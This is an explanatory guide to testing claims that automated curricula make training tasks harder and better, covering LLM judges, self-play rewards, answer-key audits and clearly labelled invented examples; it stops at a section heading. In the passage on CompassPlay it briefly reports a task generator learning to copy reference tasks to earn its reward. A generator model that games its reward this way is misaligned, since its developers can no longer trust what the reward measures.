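# How to validate claims that automated curricula make training tasks harder and better

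## Automated curricula and what "harder" and "better" can mean

In machine learning, a curriculum is an order or selection of training examples, usually running from easy to hard. For a long time, people set the order themselves or used a simple formula based on something like sentence length. In an automated curriculum, AI models write, rewrite or select the tasks on which a model trains. This generally happens in rounds, each intended to be harder than the last. The main attraction is lower cost, since people write hard problems slowly and tire of it, and a fixed set of problems stops being hard once a model has learned to solve it.

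People who build automated curricula commonly claim that the later tasks are both harder and better. Their evidence is often a rising average score from an LLM judge, a large language model that rates each task. The score may rise because the tasks got harder, because they got longer, or because somebody changed the judge. Anyone testing the claim first needs to know how the tasks were made and what "harder" and "better" are supposed to mean.

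A seed task is an original task from which a procedure makes new ones. The generator is the model that writes or rewrites tasks (some papers call it the challenger or proposer), and a solver is a model that attempts them, often the model being trained. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The answer key is the answer a checker uses to mark attempts, and the solve rate is the share of a solver's rollouts on a task that match the answer key.

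### Rewriting existing tasks

Evol-Instruct is the model case of a rewriting procedure. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *WizardLM*, started from 52,000 instructions that a language model had produced from 175 human-written ones, and had ChatGPT rewrite them over four rounds. In each round the procedure picks one of six prompts at random for each instruction. Five of the prompts deepen the task:

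- add one more constraint or requirement;
- increase the depth and breadth of the question;
- replace general concepts with more specific ones;
- ask explicitly for several steps of reasoning where a few simple thoughts would have done;
- complicate the input by adding data, such as a table or a piece of code.

The sixth prompt broadens the collection. It requests a brand-new task in the same domain, on a rarer subject, of similar length and difficulty.

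In the deepening prompts, Xu and colleagues tell ChatGPT to make the task "a bit harder" for AI systems while keeping it reasonable for people. In all but the data-adding prompt, they also limit the addition to 10 to 20 words. They wanted difficulty to increase gradually because they expected a large number of extremely complex instructions to harm the trained model's ability to generalise.

ChatGPT then answers the task it rewrote, and its answer becomes the training response. A filter discards the rewrite if any of these is true: ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing to the original; the response contains "sorry" and is under 80 words; the response consists only of punctuation and stop words (such as "the" and "of"); or the rewrite contains phrases copied from its instructions, such as "given prompt". If a rewrite is discarded, the previous version returns to the pool for another attempt.

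None of the four rules checks whether the task has an answer or whether ChatGPT's answer is right. A maths problem that gains two contradictory conditions in round two will pass if ChatGPT answers it fluently. The "sorry" rule even removes some tasks that are too hard for ChatGPT.

The random choice of prompt also affects comparisons between rounds. If no rewrite fails, about 58% of third-round tasks, or (5/6)³, will have gone through three deepening steps. The other 42% will have gone through at least one step that replaces the task with a new one of similar difficulty, so comparing them with their seeds means comparing different problems.

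### Self-play

In self-play the generator learns which tasks to write, and it needs no seeds. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, made two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them, and trained them in turn. One round goes like this:

1. The Challenger writes a question, and the Solver, frozen for now, answers it ten times.
2. The most common of the ten answers becomes the pseudo-label, meaning an answer key that a model has produced. Call the share of the ten answers that match it *p*.
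3. The Challenger earns 1 − 2|*p* − 1/2|, less a penalty if the question resembles many others in the same batch. Training then makes high-earning questions more likely.
4. The updated Challenger writes 8,000 new questions. The Solver answers each ten times, and only questions with between three and seven matching answers survive.
5. The Solver trains on the survivors, with the pseudo-labels as the key. Then the next round begins.

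The reward is 1 when *p* is 0.5, 0.6 when *p* is 0.7, 0.2 when *p* is 0.9, and 0 when all ten answers agree. It is based on the idea that a solver learns most when it succeeds about half the time.

But *p* measures how often the Solver agrees with itself, not its success rate. Huang and colleagues call it the Solver's "empirical accuracy", although it is calculated without reference to the correct answer. If the Solver gives the same wrong answer five times out of ten, the Challenger receives the full reward, and the wrong answer goes into the answer key. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps the formula but calls *p* the majority-answer vote share, which is a better name.

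Ambiguous questions are a particular problem for this reward. Huang and colleagues point out that a very low *p* often means the question is ambiguous or badly posed, so the filter also serves as quality control. This works when the Solver's answers scatter. But if a question has two natural readings and the Solver splits six to four between them, the question earns 0.8 and falls well within the range the filter keeps. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) filters its tool-use tasks in a similar way, keeping those with solve rates of 0.25 to 0.75, and also requires one answer to be the unique majority. This requirement catches a five-five tie but not a six-four split. For its logic puzzles, the same system uses a program to check that each puzzle is valid and has a single solution, which is a much stronger guarantee.

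An outside checker also changes what the reward measures. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model proposes and solves programming tasks, and running the code supplies the true answer, so the solve rate measures how often the solver is correct. The proposer's reward is 0 if the solve rate is 0 or 1, and 1 minus the solve rate otherwise. Zhao and colleagues describe this as rewarding moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest rewards for tasks that the solver almost never gets right. The reward is 0.9 at a solve rate of 10%, compared with 0.5 at 50%. Two self-play systems can therefore both be described as aiming at "the right difficulty" while pushing their generators towards quite different tasks.

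### Why a task can be too hard to teach anything

Both self-play systems rely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't require worked solutions. The model attempts a task, a program compares the final answer with the key, and the attempt earns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Training then makes the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of unsuccessful ones less likely.

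"Did well" needs a point of comparison. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that trains both of R-Zero's models, the comparison is with the other attempts at the same task. The model makes a group of *G* rollouts, and each one gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

In practice, the denominator includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. Suppose two of eight rollouts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then shifts the model towards what the two right attempts did. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards for those eight rollouts.

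For a task that the model solves with true probability *p*, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance of such a wasted group as *p*^G + (1 − *p*)^G. With eight rollouts, that is under 1% at *p* = 0.5, 43% at *p* = 0.9 and 85% at *p* = 0.02. At *p* = 0 every group is wasted, however the tasks are chosen. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) samples extra tasks and discards those on which the rollouts all succeed or all fail. Such groups are wasted under plain group-average scoring, but *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several ways to avoid this, including RL-ZVP, which draws a signal from the model's uncertainty over individual words even when all the rewards agree.

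Harder tasks are more useful only up to a point, and an impossible task is useless. A mean solve rate can hide how many tasks are useful. If the mean is 41% across 400 tasks, the solver might solve each one about four times in ten, so that nearly every group of attempts provides a training signal. Or it might always solve 164 of them and never solve the other 236, so that no group does. Even when there is a signal, it can be wrong, because an incorrect answer key trains the model to produce the wrong answer.

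### An invented example

The following example and its numbers are invented, and every step of the validation will use them. A team has 400 maths problems as seeds. A generator rewrites each seed in three successive rounds, using only deepening operations, so each third-round task can be traced to one seed. An LLM judge from the same model family as the generator scores the 400 seeds and the 400 third-round tasks for difficulty out of 10.

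| Invented measurement | 400 seeds | 400 third-round rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Mean judge score (out of 10) | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| Mean length (words) | 60 | 140 |
| Reference solver's accuracy | 62% | 41% |

The team tests task sets from different rounds on the same unchanged model, called the reference solver. The team concludes that its curriculum makes tasks harder and better.

Two different kinds of measurement moved substantially in the expected direction, which at first seems like decent evidence. But the tasks also more than doubled in length. The generator added 80 words over three rounds, while Evol-Instruct's word limit would have allowed 60.

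### Five meanings of "harder"

Suppose one of the invented seeds reads: how many positive divisors does 360 have? (The answer is 24.)

A rewrite can add constraints without making a task harder. "How many divisors of 360 are prime and greater than 3?" has two more conditions than the seed but is easier, because only 5 qualifies. A rewrite can also add steps, for example by asking the solver to find the number of divisors, add 1, square the result and give the remainder on division by 7. This triples the working but requires no new ideas. It may still lower the solve rate slightly, since each step is another chance to make a mistake. Constraints and steps are properties of the text or the solution, so counting them doesn't establish whether a task is harder for anyone.

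"Harder" can also mean harder for people, which doesn't always make a task harder for a model. Summing the cubes of all 24 divisors is tedious by hand, but a model that can run programs can do it in one line of code.

A single solver's failures measure difficulty for that model. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) observes that in self-play, one solver's uncertainty cannot separate easy questions from questions that fit that solver's learned biases. Its failures may likewise reflect its own blind spots, so a claim that tasks are harder for models in general needs evidence from several solvers from different families. Difficulty for one model also changes as the model trains. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, define difficulty as 1 minus the current model's solve rate. They tracked 1,495 school maths problems through a training run and found that the difficulty of individual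 problems changed substantially, in both directions. A claim that a task is hard for a model in training therefore needs to specify the checkpoint.

Researchers often mix these meanings. Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP*, reviewed 107 curriculum strategies from 90 papers and sorted their difficulty measures by whether they need information about the target task and whether they need information from a model. Text length needs neither, an LLM's difficulty rating needs a model but not the task's answer, and a solve rate needs both. Toborek and colleagues warn that results from different categories may not concern the same notion of difficulty. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026) gives some evidence for this. On SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, difficulty measures that use task information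 behaved largely independently of measures that don't. This is only one dataset, and not a mathematical one, but the result makes a rating based on a question's text a doubtful substitute for testing a solver on the question.

### Four meanings of "better"

A task can be better because it is correct, with consistent conditions and a correct answer key. It can also be better because it is clear enough that competent readers interpret it the same way, because it is new rather than a copy of a seed, another generated task or a test problem, or because it is useful for training.

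A task can be better in one of these senses but not another, and a harder task isn't necessarily better in any of them. The easiest way to lower a task's solve rate is to break it. If a necessary condition is deleted, solvers can match the answer key only by luck. Toborek and colleagues found that some curricula count noisy or unreliable examples as "hard", which mixes up difficulty with data cleaning.

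Tasks can also be useful without being novel. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a generator for tasks whose training effect points in the same direction as that of a reference objective. This reward is closer to a measure of usefulness than any difficulty score is. But when the reference tasks also appeared in the generator's prompt, the generator could learn to copy them, and the system needed an extra weight on novelty to reduce the copying. Harder tasks are not reliably more useful either. In Li and colleagues' experiments, moderately harder problems helped, but still harder ones hurt.

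### One score for two things

Xu and colleagues used ChatGPT to show that their instructions got harder with each round. In a short prompt, they told it to rate the "difficulty and complexity" of a question with one overall score from 1 to 10, where higher means more of both, and to give no reasons. The average score rose from 3.00 for the original instructions to 5.48 after one round and 7.08 after four.

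Difficulty and complexity are different. Fermat's last theorem takes one line to state but took more than 350 years to prove. A seating-plan puzzle with nine guests and twelve easy conditions is complex, but solving it takes only patience. If a score rises from 5 to 7 under this prompt, we can't tell which of the two increased. There is good reason to suspect complexity, because four of the five deepening operations add material to a task or detail to its wording. The judge is also given only the question, without an answer key or attempted solutions, so it has little to base its score on besides how hard the question looks.

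Xu and colleagues used the scores only to describe their data afterwards, not to steer generation or training, and they compared them with human ratings. Other people go wrong when they treat the same kind of score as proof.

### What it takes for a score to measure difficulty

Psychologists faced this problem with tests of intelligence and anxiety. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property, or "construct", it is said to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the classic account, compares it with two simpler kinds of validity. Content validity means that the test items fairly sample the domain of interest. Criterion validity means that the score correlates with an outside measure the tester cares about. It is concurrent if the tester takes both measures at about the same time and predictive if the outside measure comes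 later. Construct validity becomes the issue when no outside measure is good enough to establish what the test measures.

A wrong answer key lowers a task's solve rate without making the task harder, so the solve rate also needs checking before it is used as a criterion for difficulty.

Cronbach and Meehl suggest asking what else could explain a test score. They imagine a test that correlates with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it is unrelated to social class and career aims, those negative results make ambition an unlikely explanation. They also recommend watching people take the test. If errors on a maths test come from misreading the questions, a low score doesn't show that someone is weak at maths.

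Later researchers gave names to two patterns in this kind of evidence. Convergent validity means that a measure correlates strongly with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity that it correlates less with measures of different ones. For the invented judge, the four forms come to this:

- Content: the score should reflect the kinds of difficulty that the team cares about, and not only those visible in the wording.
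- Criterion: tasks with higher scores should defeat the reference solver more often (concurrent) or, if "better" means useful, produce larger training gains later (predictive).
- Convergent: the score should agree with other evidence of difficulty, such as the time that mathematicians need.
- Discriminant: among tasks of equal difficulty, the score should not follow length, formatting or the identity of the author.

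Work on AI benchmarks suggests that researchers often skip these checks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. They advise measuring the parts of a compound concept separately, which would split the "difficulty and complexity" score in two.

Convergent evidence can mislead when the measures share a method. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. Two LLM judges that read the same question under the same prompt use nearly the same method, so their agreement is weak evidence that either one measures difficulty. Agreement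 between a judge and a solver is stronger evidence because the two methods can go wrong in different ways.

### Rival explanations

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "construct-irrelevant variance" for changes in a score that are unrelated to the construct, and gives verbosity as an example. The table lists six sources of it for the invented case.

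| Rival explanation | How it could move the numbers | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The judge scores longer text higher than its content warrants (length bias) | Pad the seeds to 140 words without changing the mathematics, and have the same judge score them |
| Ambiguity | Solvers split between two readings, and the key fits only one | Have two mathematicians, working apart, write down what each task asks; look for two large clusters in the solver's answers |
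| Wrong key | Right answers count as failures | Solve a random sample afresh, by hand or with code, without looking at the key |
| Obscure facts | The solver can do the reasoning but lacks a definition or a fact | State the fact in the task and run the solver again |
| Truncated attempts | The solver reaches its length limit before giving an answer | Count the cut-off attempts, raise the limit and rerun |
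| Changed judge | A new model version or a new prompt shifts every score upwards | Have the present judge rescore the unchanged seeds in the same session as the rewrites |

Most of these rival explanations affect only one of the two main measurements. Changing the judge raises the score without affecting accuracy. Wrong answer keys and truncated attempts lower accuracy, but they don't affect the score if the judge sees only the question. The rise in score and fall in accuracy are therefore weak evidence that the tasks became harder. Length bias could explain the rise and wrong keys the fall, even if the tasks were no harder than before.

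Defective tasks alone could explain the fall from 62% to 41%. Suppose the rewrites are no harder than the seeds, and the solver gets 62% of the sound ones and none of the defective ones. If *d* is the defective share, then 0.62 × (1 − *d*) = 0.41, so *d* is about 0.34, or roughly 135 of the 400 tasks. The error rate in R-Zero's answer keys was above 34% by the third round.

### Writing the claim down first

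Someone who claims that a curriculum makes tasks "harder and better" can defend the claim against almost any result. If the solve rate doesn't fall, they can say the tasks are richer, and if training doesn't help, they can say the tasks are at least more challenging. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same difficulty with psychological tests. If one person takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness will not convince the other. The tester therefore has to define the terms, choose the comparison and state which result would refute the claim before collecting the data.

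The invented team already knows its three pairs of numbers, so it cannot "predict" them. It can still commit itself on measurements that it has not yet made. A usable version of the first half of its claim might read:

We call a task harder if the reference solver solves it less often. We compare each third-round rewrite with its seed. Reviewers who do not know which tasks are rewrites check every task and answer key, and we drop both members of a pair if either is defective. We set the length limit high enough that fewer than 1% of attempts reach it. We predict that the mean solve rate on the remaining rewrites will be at least 5 percentage points below the rate on their seeds. We count the claim as false if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lies below 5 points, and the result as undecided if the interval includes 5 points.

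The 5-point threshold is a judgement about the smallest difference that would still matter, and another team might choose 10. It matters more that the team chooses the number before seeing the result. The separate "undecided" category also matters, because without it readers can take a small, noisy study as either a refutation or a success.

The judge's scores need a separate claim and a separate comparison set, made by padding the seeds to 140 words without adding any mathematics. If the padded seeds score about as high as the rewrites, the rise from 4.8 to 6.9 is not evidence that the rewrites are harder, regardless of the solver's results.

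A team that calls its tasks "better" has to split that into up to four claims, about correctness, clarity, novelty and usefulness, and say what result would refute each one. For correctness and clarity, it can state a maximum share of defective tasks, and for novelty, a maximum share of near-copies. Usefulness requires a training comparison, which depends on the wording of the claim. If the team claims that the rewritten tasks are worth more than the seeds, it should train one model on each set. If it claims that the easy-to-hard order helps, it must train two models on the same rewritten tasks, one in that order and one in shuffled order. Toborek and colleagues similarly require that when a curriculum alters its examples, the baseline include the altered examples too, because otherwise the effect of the order can't be separated from the effect of the new material.

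## Checking that the new tasks are solvable and correctly answered

The tasks need an audit before anyone measures their difficulty, because every solver fails a broken task, which makes it look hard. Using more attempts, stronger solvers or solvers from several model families won't reveal the problem, because they all fail too and their agreement looks like good evidence that the task is difficult.

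Rewriting can break a task in three main ways. If a rewrite of the invented seed about the divisors of 360 drops the word "positive", the question becomes ambiguous, because the answer is 24 or 48 depending on whether negative divisors count. If the rewrite asks for an odd divisor above 100, the question is impossible, because the largest odd divisor of 360 is 45. A sound question can also come with an incorrect answer key, such as 22 for the original seed. In *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) used one model to improve the instructions that another model followed when rewriting tasks. They list unsolvable questions among the failures to correct, such as one that asks for a positive *a* where *a* + 5 = 0.

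### Running the audit

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the same size from each round, including the seeds, and shuffle the samples together so that reviewers can't tell which round a task came from.
2. Have two solvers work on each task separately, without seeing the key. They can be mathematicians or strong models, but preferably not models from the generator's family.
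3. Where a program can compute the answer, write and run one.
4. Compare the answers with each other and with the key. If they all match, count the task as valid for now. If not, a person reads the task and decides what went wrong.
5. For each round, report the numbers of wrong keys, ambiguous tasks, impossible tasks and unresolved cases separately.

The separate counts matter because a wrong key needs correcting, an ambiguous task needs rewording, and an impossible task usually needs removing. Hiding the key matters because a reviewer who sees "22" before solving the task may only check whether it looks plausible.

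Some evidence suggests that voting is more accurate when the solutions come from different model families. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, tested voting on 500 existing programming tasks whose correct outputs were known. Voting among four solutions from DeepSeek-R1 gave the correct output 89.9% of the time. With two solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and two from a Qwen model, this rose to 92.6%, a modest gain that required no extra solutions.

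### Difficulty and key errors in R-Zero

Huang and colleagues measured both the difficulty of the questions and the accuracy of the answer key in R-Zero, a self-play system whose Solver produces the key, called pseudo-labels, by majority vote. They took 200 questions that had passed filtering from each of the first three rounds, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer them, and treated its answers as correct. The table shows how often each model and the pseudo-labels matched GPT-4o's answers.

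| Questions from | Untrained base model | Solver after round 1 | Solver after round 2 | Solver after round 3 | Pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 48.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% | 79.0% |
| Round 2 | 52.5% | 53.0% | 51.5% | 53.5% | 69.0% |
| Round 3 | 44.0% | 47.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% | 63.0% |

The accuracy of the round-1 Solver, which stayed fixed for this comparison, fell from 59.0% to 47.0%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the questions became intrinsically harder. A fixed solver is the right tool for this, but the samples are small. The standard error of the difference is

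√(0.59 × 0.41/200 + 0.47 × 0.53/200) ≈ 0.050

so the 95% confidence interval is 12 points plus or minus about 10. The true fall could be as small as 2 points or as large as 22. The fall in pseudo-label accuracy, 16 points plus or minus 9, is better established than the fall in the Solver's accuracy.

The other two Solvers also did worse on later questions, but this adds less evidence than it seems to, because all the Solvers answered the same questions. If the third sample happened to be unusually hard, all their scores would have dropped.

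The untrained base model's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 52.5% and then dropped to 44.0%. The overall fall of 4 points, again plus or minus about 10, is consistent with a real increase in difficulty. But the lack of a steady fall matters, because the base model is the only one of the four that had not trained on questions from any of these rounds. The round-1 Solver had trained on questions from the round-1 Challenger. It beat the base model by 11 points on that Challenger's questions, but by only half a point on the second set and 3 points on the third. Some of its 12-point fall may reflect the loss of that advantage. The round-3 Solver had trained on questions from all three rounds and still fell by 10.5 points. That fall is also hard to interpret, because the less accurate answer keys in later rounds may have made those questions less useful for training.

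The assumption about GPT-4o also matters because Huang and colleagues marked the Solvers' answers against GPT-4o's, so its errors can lower the Solvers' scores in this table. Errors in the pseudo-labels can't directly lower them. If GPT-4o was right on every round-1 question but wrong on 20% of the round-3 questions, and the Solver never matched those wrong answers, that alone would lower the Solver's accuracy from 59% to 47% (0.59 × 0.80). An impossible question has no right answer for GPT-4o to give.

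In an appendix, Huang and colleagues use labels from Google's Gemini and report pseudo-label accuracies of 71.0%, 56.2% and 48.8% for the same three rounds, and 42.2% for a fourth. These lower figures don't establish that GPT-4o was too lenient, because the samples differ. With 200 questions, every percentage must be a multiple of 0.5, and 56.2 isn't. All the appendix figures are multiples of 0.2, which fits the sample of 500 questions mentioned there. Huang and colleagues also say that the 200 questions were filtered, but they don't say whether the larger sample was. The gap in round 3 is 14 points, plus or minus about 8, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but either the annotator or the choice of questions could have caused it.

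The evidence that the answer keys became less accurate each round is stronger than the evidence for how much their accuracy fell. Both annotators found the decline, and the Gemini labels show the same decline for two smaller models.

*VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a self-play system that asks questions about images. The accuracy of its fixed round-1 model fell from 44.0% to 42.5% and then 40.0%. The accuracy of the answer keys, as estimated using another model, ChatGLM-Flash, fell more, from 72% to 65% and then 61%.

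### A curriculum in which difficulty and key agreement rose together

Questions can get harder without their answer keys becoming less accurate. In *D2Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the question-writing model receives a real problem and its solution as a reference for each new question. The system selects reference problems that are moderately difficult for the current solver, so these problems become harder as the solver improves.

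To test each round's questions, Zhang and colleagues generated four from each of 500 real problems. They measured difficulty as the percentage of 32 attempts that the untrained base model failed. They also had the fully trained solver answer each question ten times and checked whether its majority answer matched the answer from GPT-5.2, a much newer OpenAI model than GPT-4o.

| Questions from | 4B model: difficulty | 4B model: key agreement | 8B model: difficulty | 8B model: key agreement |
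|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 58.1 | 64.5% | 45.7 | 65.7% |
| Round 2 | 70.7 | 70.8% | 64.4 | 72.1% |
| Round 3 | 73.9 | 76.5% | 70.7 | 75.3% |

(4B and 8B mean four and eight billion parameters.) These results are much better evidence of increasing difficulty than R-Zero's. The base model failed more often even as disagreement over the answer keys fell, so worsening keys probably don't explain the increase in failures. The samples are also ten times as large as R-Zero's.

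The rise in key agreement is harder to interpret. Unlike in R-Zero, where each round's current Solver produced the keys, the same final solver answered the questions from all three rounds, so a change of solver can't explain the rise. But the final solver had trained on questions from round 3 and might have had an advantage on them. GPT-5.2 also checked the pseudo-labels used in training, which could have made the solver more likely to give GPT-5.2's answers, including its mistakes. Even in round 3, the solver and GPT-5.2 disagreed on about a quarter of the questions.

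Zhang and colleagues compared their questions with R-Zero's and found that R-Zero's answer-key agreement soon levelled off, whereas Huang and colleagues had found that it kept falling. The trend evidently depends on how key quality is measured, so an audit should use the same solvers and rules for every round.

Reviewers have to solve the tasks, because a reviewer who only skims them could easily accept a broken question or reject a valid one. Zhang and colleagues print an example of each kind of question. A round 1 question describes an isosceles triangle with a vertex at (0, 10) and a base between (5, 10) and (15, 10), but all three points lie on one line, so there is no triangle. A round 3 question asks for the positive integer *k* such that the roots of *x*³ − 12*x*² + *kx* − 1080 are three distinct collinear points in the complex plane. This looks broken because any three real roots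 are collinear. But if all the roots were real, *k* would be negative, so two roots must be non-real, and the only answer is 302.

### What a strong solver's failure cannot prove

Checking thousands of tasks by hand is expensive, so some teams use a strong model to flag suspicious ones. Wu and colleagues did this for the programming tasks in X-Coder. They chose the expected output for each test by a vote among candidate programs from several models, then had GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, attempt the task. They discarded the task if GPT-5's program failed every test, which removed about 36.9% of the tasks. They reasoned that if such a capable model fails completely, the task is probably ambiguous or underspecified.

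That is a reasonable way to clean a training set, but GPT-5's failure on a task doesn't establish that the task is defective. The task could be sound but too hard for GPT-5, or its expected outputs could be wrong, in which case a correct program would fail. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, and they found examples in their own audit. They checked 150 tasks by hand and judged 90.0% to be well defined, but only 87.3% had correct test outputs. Of the incorrect outputs, 94% came from tasks that asked for a function without specifying standard input and output, so their tests expected an empty output. A person could identify this fault by reading a few of the tasks, but not from a strong solver's failures. Wu and colleagues added a simple rule to remove such cases.

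How strongly a failure suggests that a task is faulty also depends on the solver. In a single try, GPT-5 passed every test on 67.0% of the tasks that survived the filter. DeepSeek-R1 did so on 23.7%, so if it fails some tests, there is little reason to suspect the task.

Discarding every task that the strong solver fails also makes claims about difficulty harder to test. It removes the hardest valid tasks along with the broken ones, and probably removes more of both from later rounds. In an audit, a person should review the tasks that the solver fails.

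A strong solver can also miss a broken task by answering it confidently. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat solvability and difficulty as separate properties and argue that models often mistake impossible problems for hard ones. They tested models on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on versions of those problems with contradictions inserted.

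| Model | Solvable problems solved | Contradictory problems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 95.0% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 61.7% | 42.5% |

The best solver was the worst at noticing that a problem had no answer. There were only 47 contradictory problems, and newer models may do better. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that a model good enough to solve the tasks will also notice when they are impossible. The auditor can add deliberately broken tasks to the sample and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch only half, the audit is probably missing many real defects too, though planted contradictions may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

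For some tasks, a program can prove that there is no solution. For a game in which players combine numbers to make 24, Peng and colleagues tried every possible expression, using exact fractions. For puzzles about routes through a network, they used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. Neither method relies on a model's output, but most maths problems written in ordinary language are harder to convert into a form that a program can search.

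### How much difficulty comes from unclear wording

If one model writes a problem, its solution and the tests, running the code shows only that the solution passes the tests. The solution and the tests may both depend on a detail missing from the problem statement.

Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSynth*, found that some generated Python problems left out necessary details, such as whether a function should return "None" or −1 for an empty list. They had a model rewrite each problem to include the missing details, and accuracy rose by 5–15% for most of the models they tested. They checked 100 rewritten problems from each dataset by hand, and the core question was unchanged in every one.

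Their results allow a more direct test of a "harder" claim. One of their datasets contains only harder variants, made by a generator, of problems from MBPP, an older collection of Python problems. Before the clarification, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 66.6% of the MBPP problems and 47.8% of the harder ones, a gap of 19 points. Afterwards it solved 70.1% and 62.6%, a gap of 7.5 points, so more than half of the apparent extra difficulty disappeared when the wording improved.

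The effect wasn't as large for every model. The gap shrank from 14 points to 11 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 18 to 14 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but grew from 25 to 28 for a small Qwen model. Some of the gains may also come from the clarifications acting as hints, since a programmer who reads about empty lists no longer has to think of them. The original MBPP problems also became easier to solve, so clarifying only the rewrites will bias the comparison. A team should clarify the seeds and the rewrites under the same rules and compare the gap before and after.

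### Correcting the invented result

The invented team has promised to check all 800 of its tasks. It starts with a random sample of 100 seeds and 100 third-round rewrites, and finds the following (all the numbers are invented):

| Invented audit result | 100 seeds | 100 third-round rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 2 | 11 |
| Ambiguous | 2 | 6 |
| Impossible | 0 | 3 |
| Total invalid | 4 | 20 |

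The reference solver's accuracy was 62% on the seeds and 41% on the rewrites. If no attempt at an invalid task counts as correct, all the correct answers come from the valid tasks, so

accuracy on valid tasks = overall accuracy / (1 − share of invalid tasks)

This gives 0.62/0.96 = 64.6% for the seeds and 0.41/0.80 = 51.3% for the rewrites. The drop is 13.3 points instead of 21, so over a third of the apparent increase in difficulty came from broken tasks.

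The correction is uncertain because 20 defects in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 29%. Accuracy on the valid rewrites would be about 47% at the low end of that range, a fall of 17 points, and about 58% at the high end, a fall of only 7 points. The 4 defects among the seeds are also compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 10%, which widens the range for the fall slightly.

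The assumption that no attempt at an invalid task counts as correct may also be wrong. A solver may choose the reading of an ambiguous question that the key happens to fit, or make the same mistake as the model that wrote the key. If the solver matches the key on a share *m* of its attempts at invalid tasks, the formula becomes

accuracy on valid tasks = (overall accuracy − *m* × share invalid) / (1 − share invalid)

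If *m* is 20% for both sets, accuracy on valid tasks is 63.8% for the seeds and 46.3% for the rewrites, a fall of 17.5 points. So for these defect rates, the simple correction gives the smallest possible fall, provided *m* is the same in both sets. The team can calculate accuracy on valid and invalid tasks directly from the solver's results on the audited tasks, so it doesn't have to guess *m*, although with only 20 invalid rewrites the estimate will be rough.

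The team can also repair some of the tasks. Once the reviewers have corrected the 11 wrong answer keys, the team can regrade the solver's existing answers without running new attempts. The 6 ambiguous rewrites need new wording and new attempts, and the team has to drop the 3 impossible ones.

The team said in advance that the solve rate had to fall by at least 5 points. The corrected estimate of the drop is well above that, but the lower end of its range is close to 5 points, and the range doesn't yet include random variation in the solver's attempts. The team therefore still has to check the other 600 tasks.

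## Measuring difficulty by how often solvers succeed

Once an audit has removed the broken tasks, a lower solve rate on later tasks is good evidence that they are harder, as long as the solver stays the same. But a solver in training can change between rounds. If it solves half of the tasks in round 1 and half in round 3, the tasks may have become harder as fast as the solver improved, or neither may have changed.

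In self-play, the generator's reward makes the training solver's solve rate even less informative. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) shows mathematically that, under its own reward and a family of similar ones, the generator scores highest by writing tasks with one particular solve rate. A generator that learns to do this will keep the solve rate near that value however else the tasks change, so the rate mostly reflects the reward's target.

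In *Search Self-play* (2025), the training solver's reward rose during self-play and then declined slightly. The paper treats this decline as crucial evidence that the generator had learned to write harder tasks. That may be right, but the reward could also have declined because the solver got worse or the answer key had more mistakes.

Freezing either the solver or the question writer separates changes in question difficulty from changes in the solver's ability. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a Challenger to write questions from documents that the solver, called the Reasoner, could not see. When they gave the Reasoner from training step 200 questions from successively later Challengers, its pass rate fell from 55% to 35%. When they tested later Reasoners on questions from the step-200 Challenger, the pass rate rose from 55% to 85%. The current Reasoner's pass rate on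 the current Challenger's questions would have mixed these two trends.

A changing solver is still the right choice for selecting training tasks. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) updates the difficulty labels of old problems after each round, because a problem that was hard for last round's solver may be easy now. But "hard" then means something different in round 1 than in round 3, so counting the "hard" labels can't show whether the tasks got harder. Measuring that requires a reference solver with the same weights, prompt, tools and limits in every round.

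### Two measurements with fixed solvers

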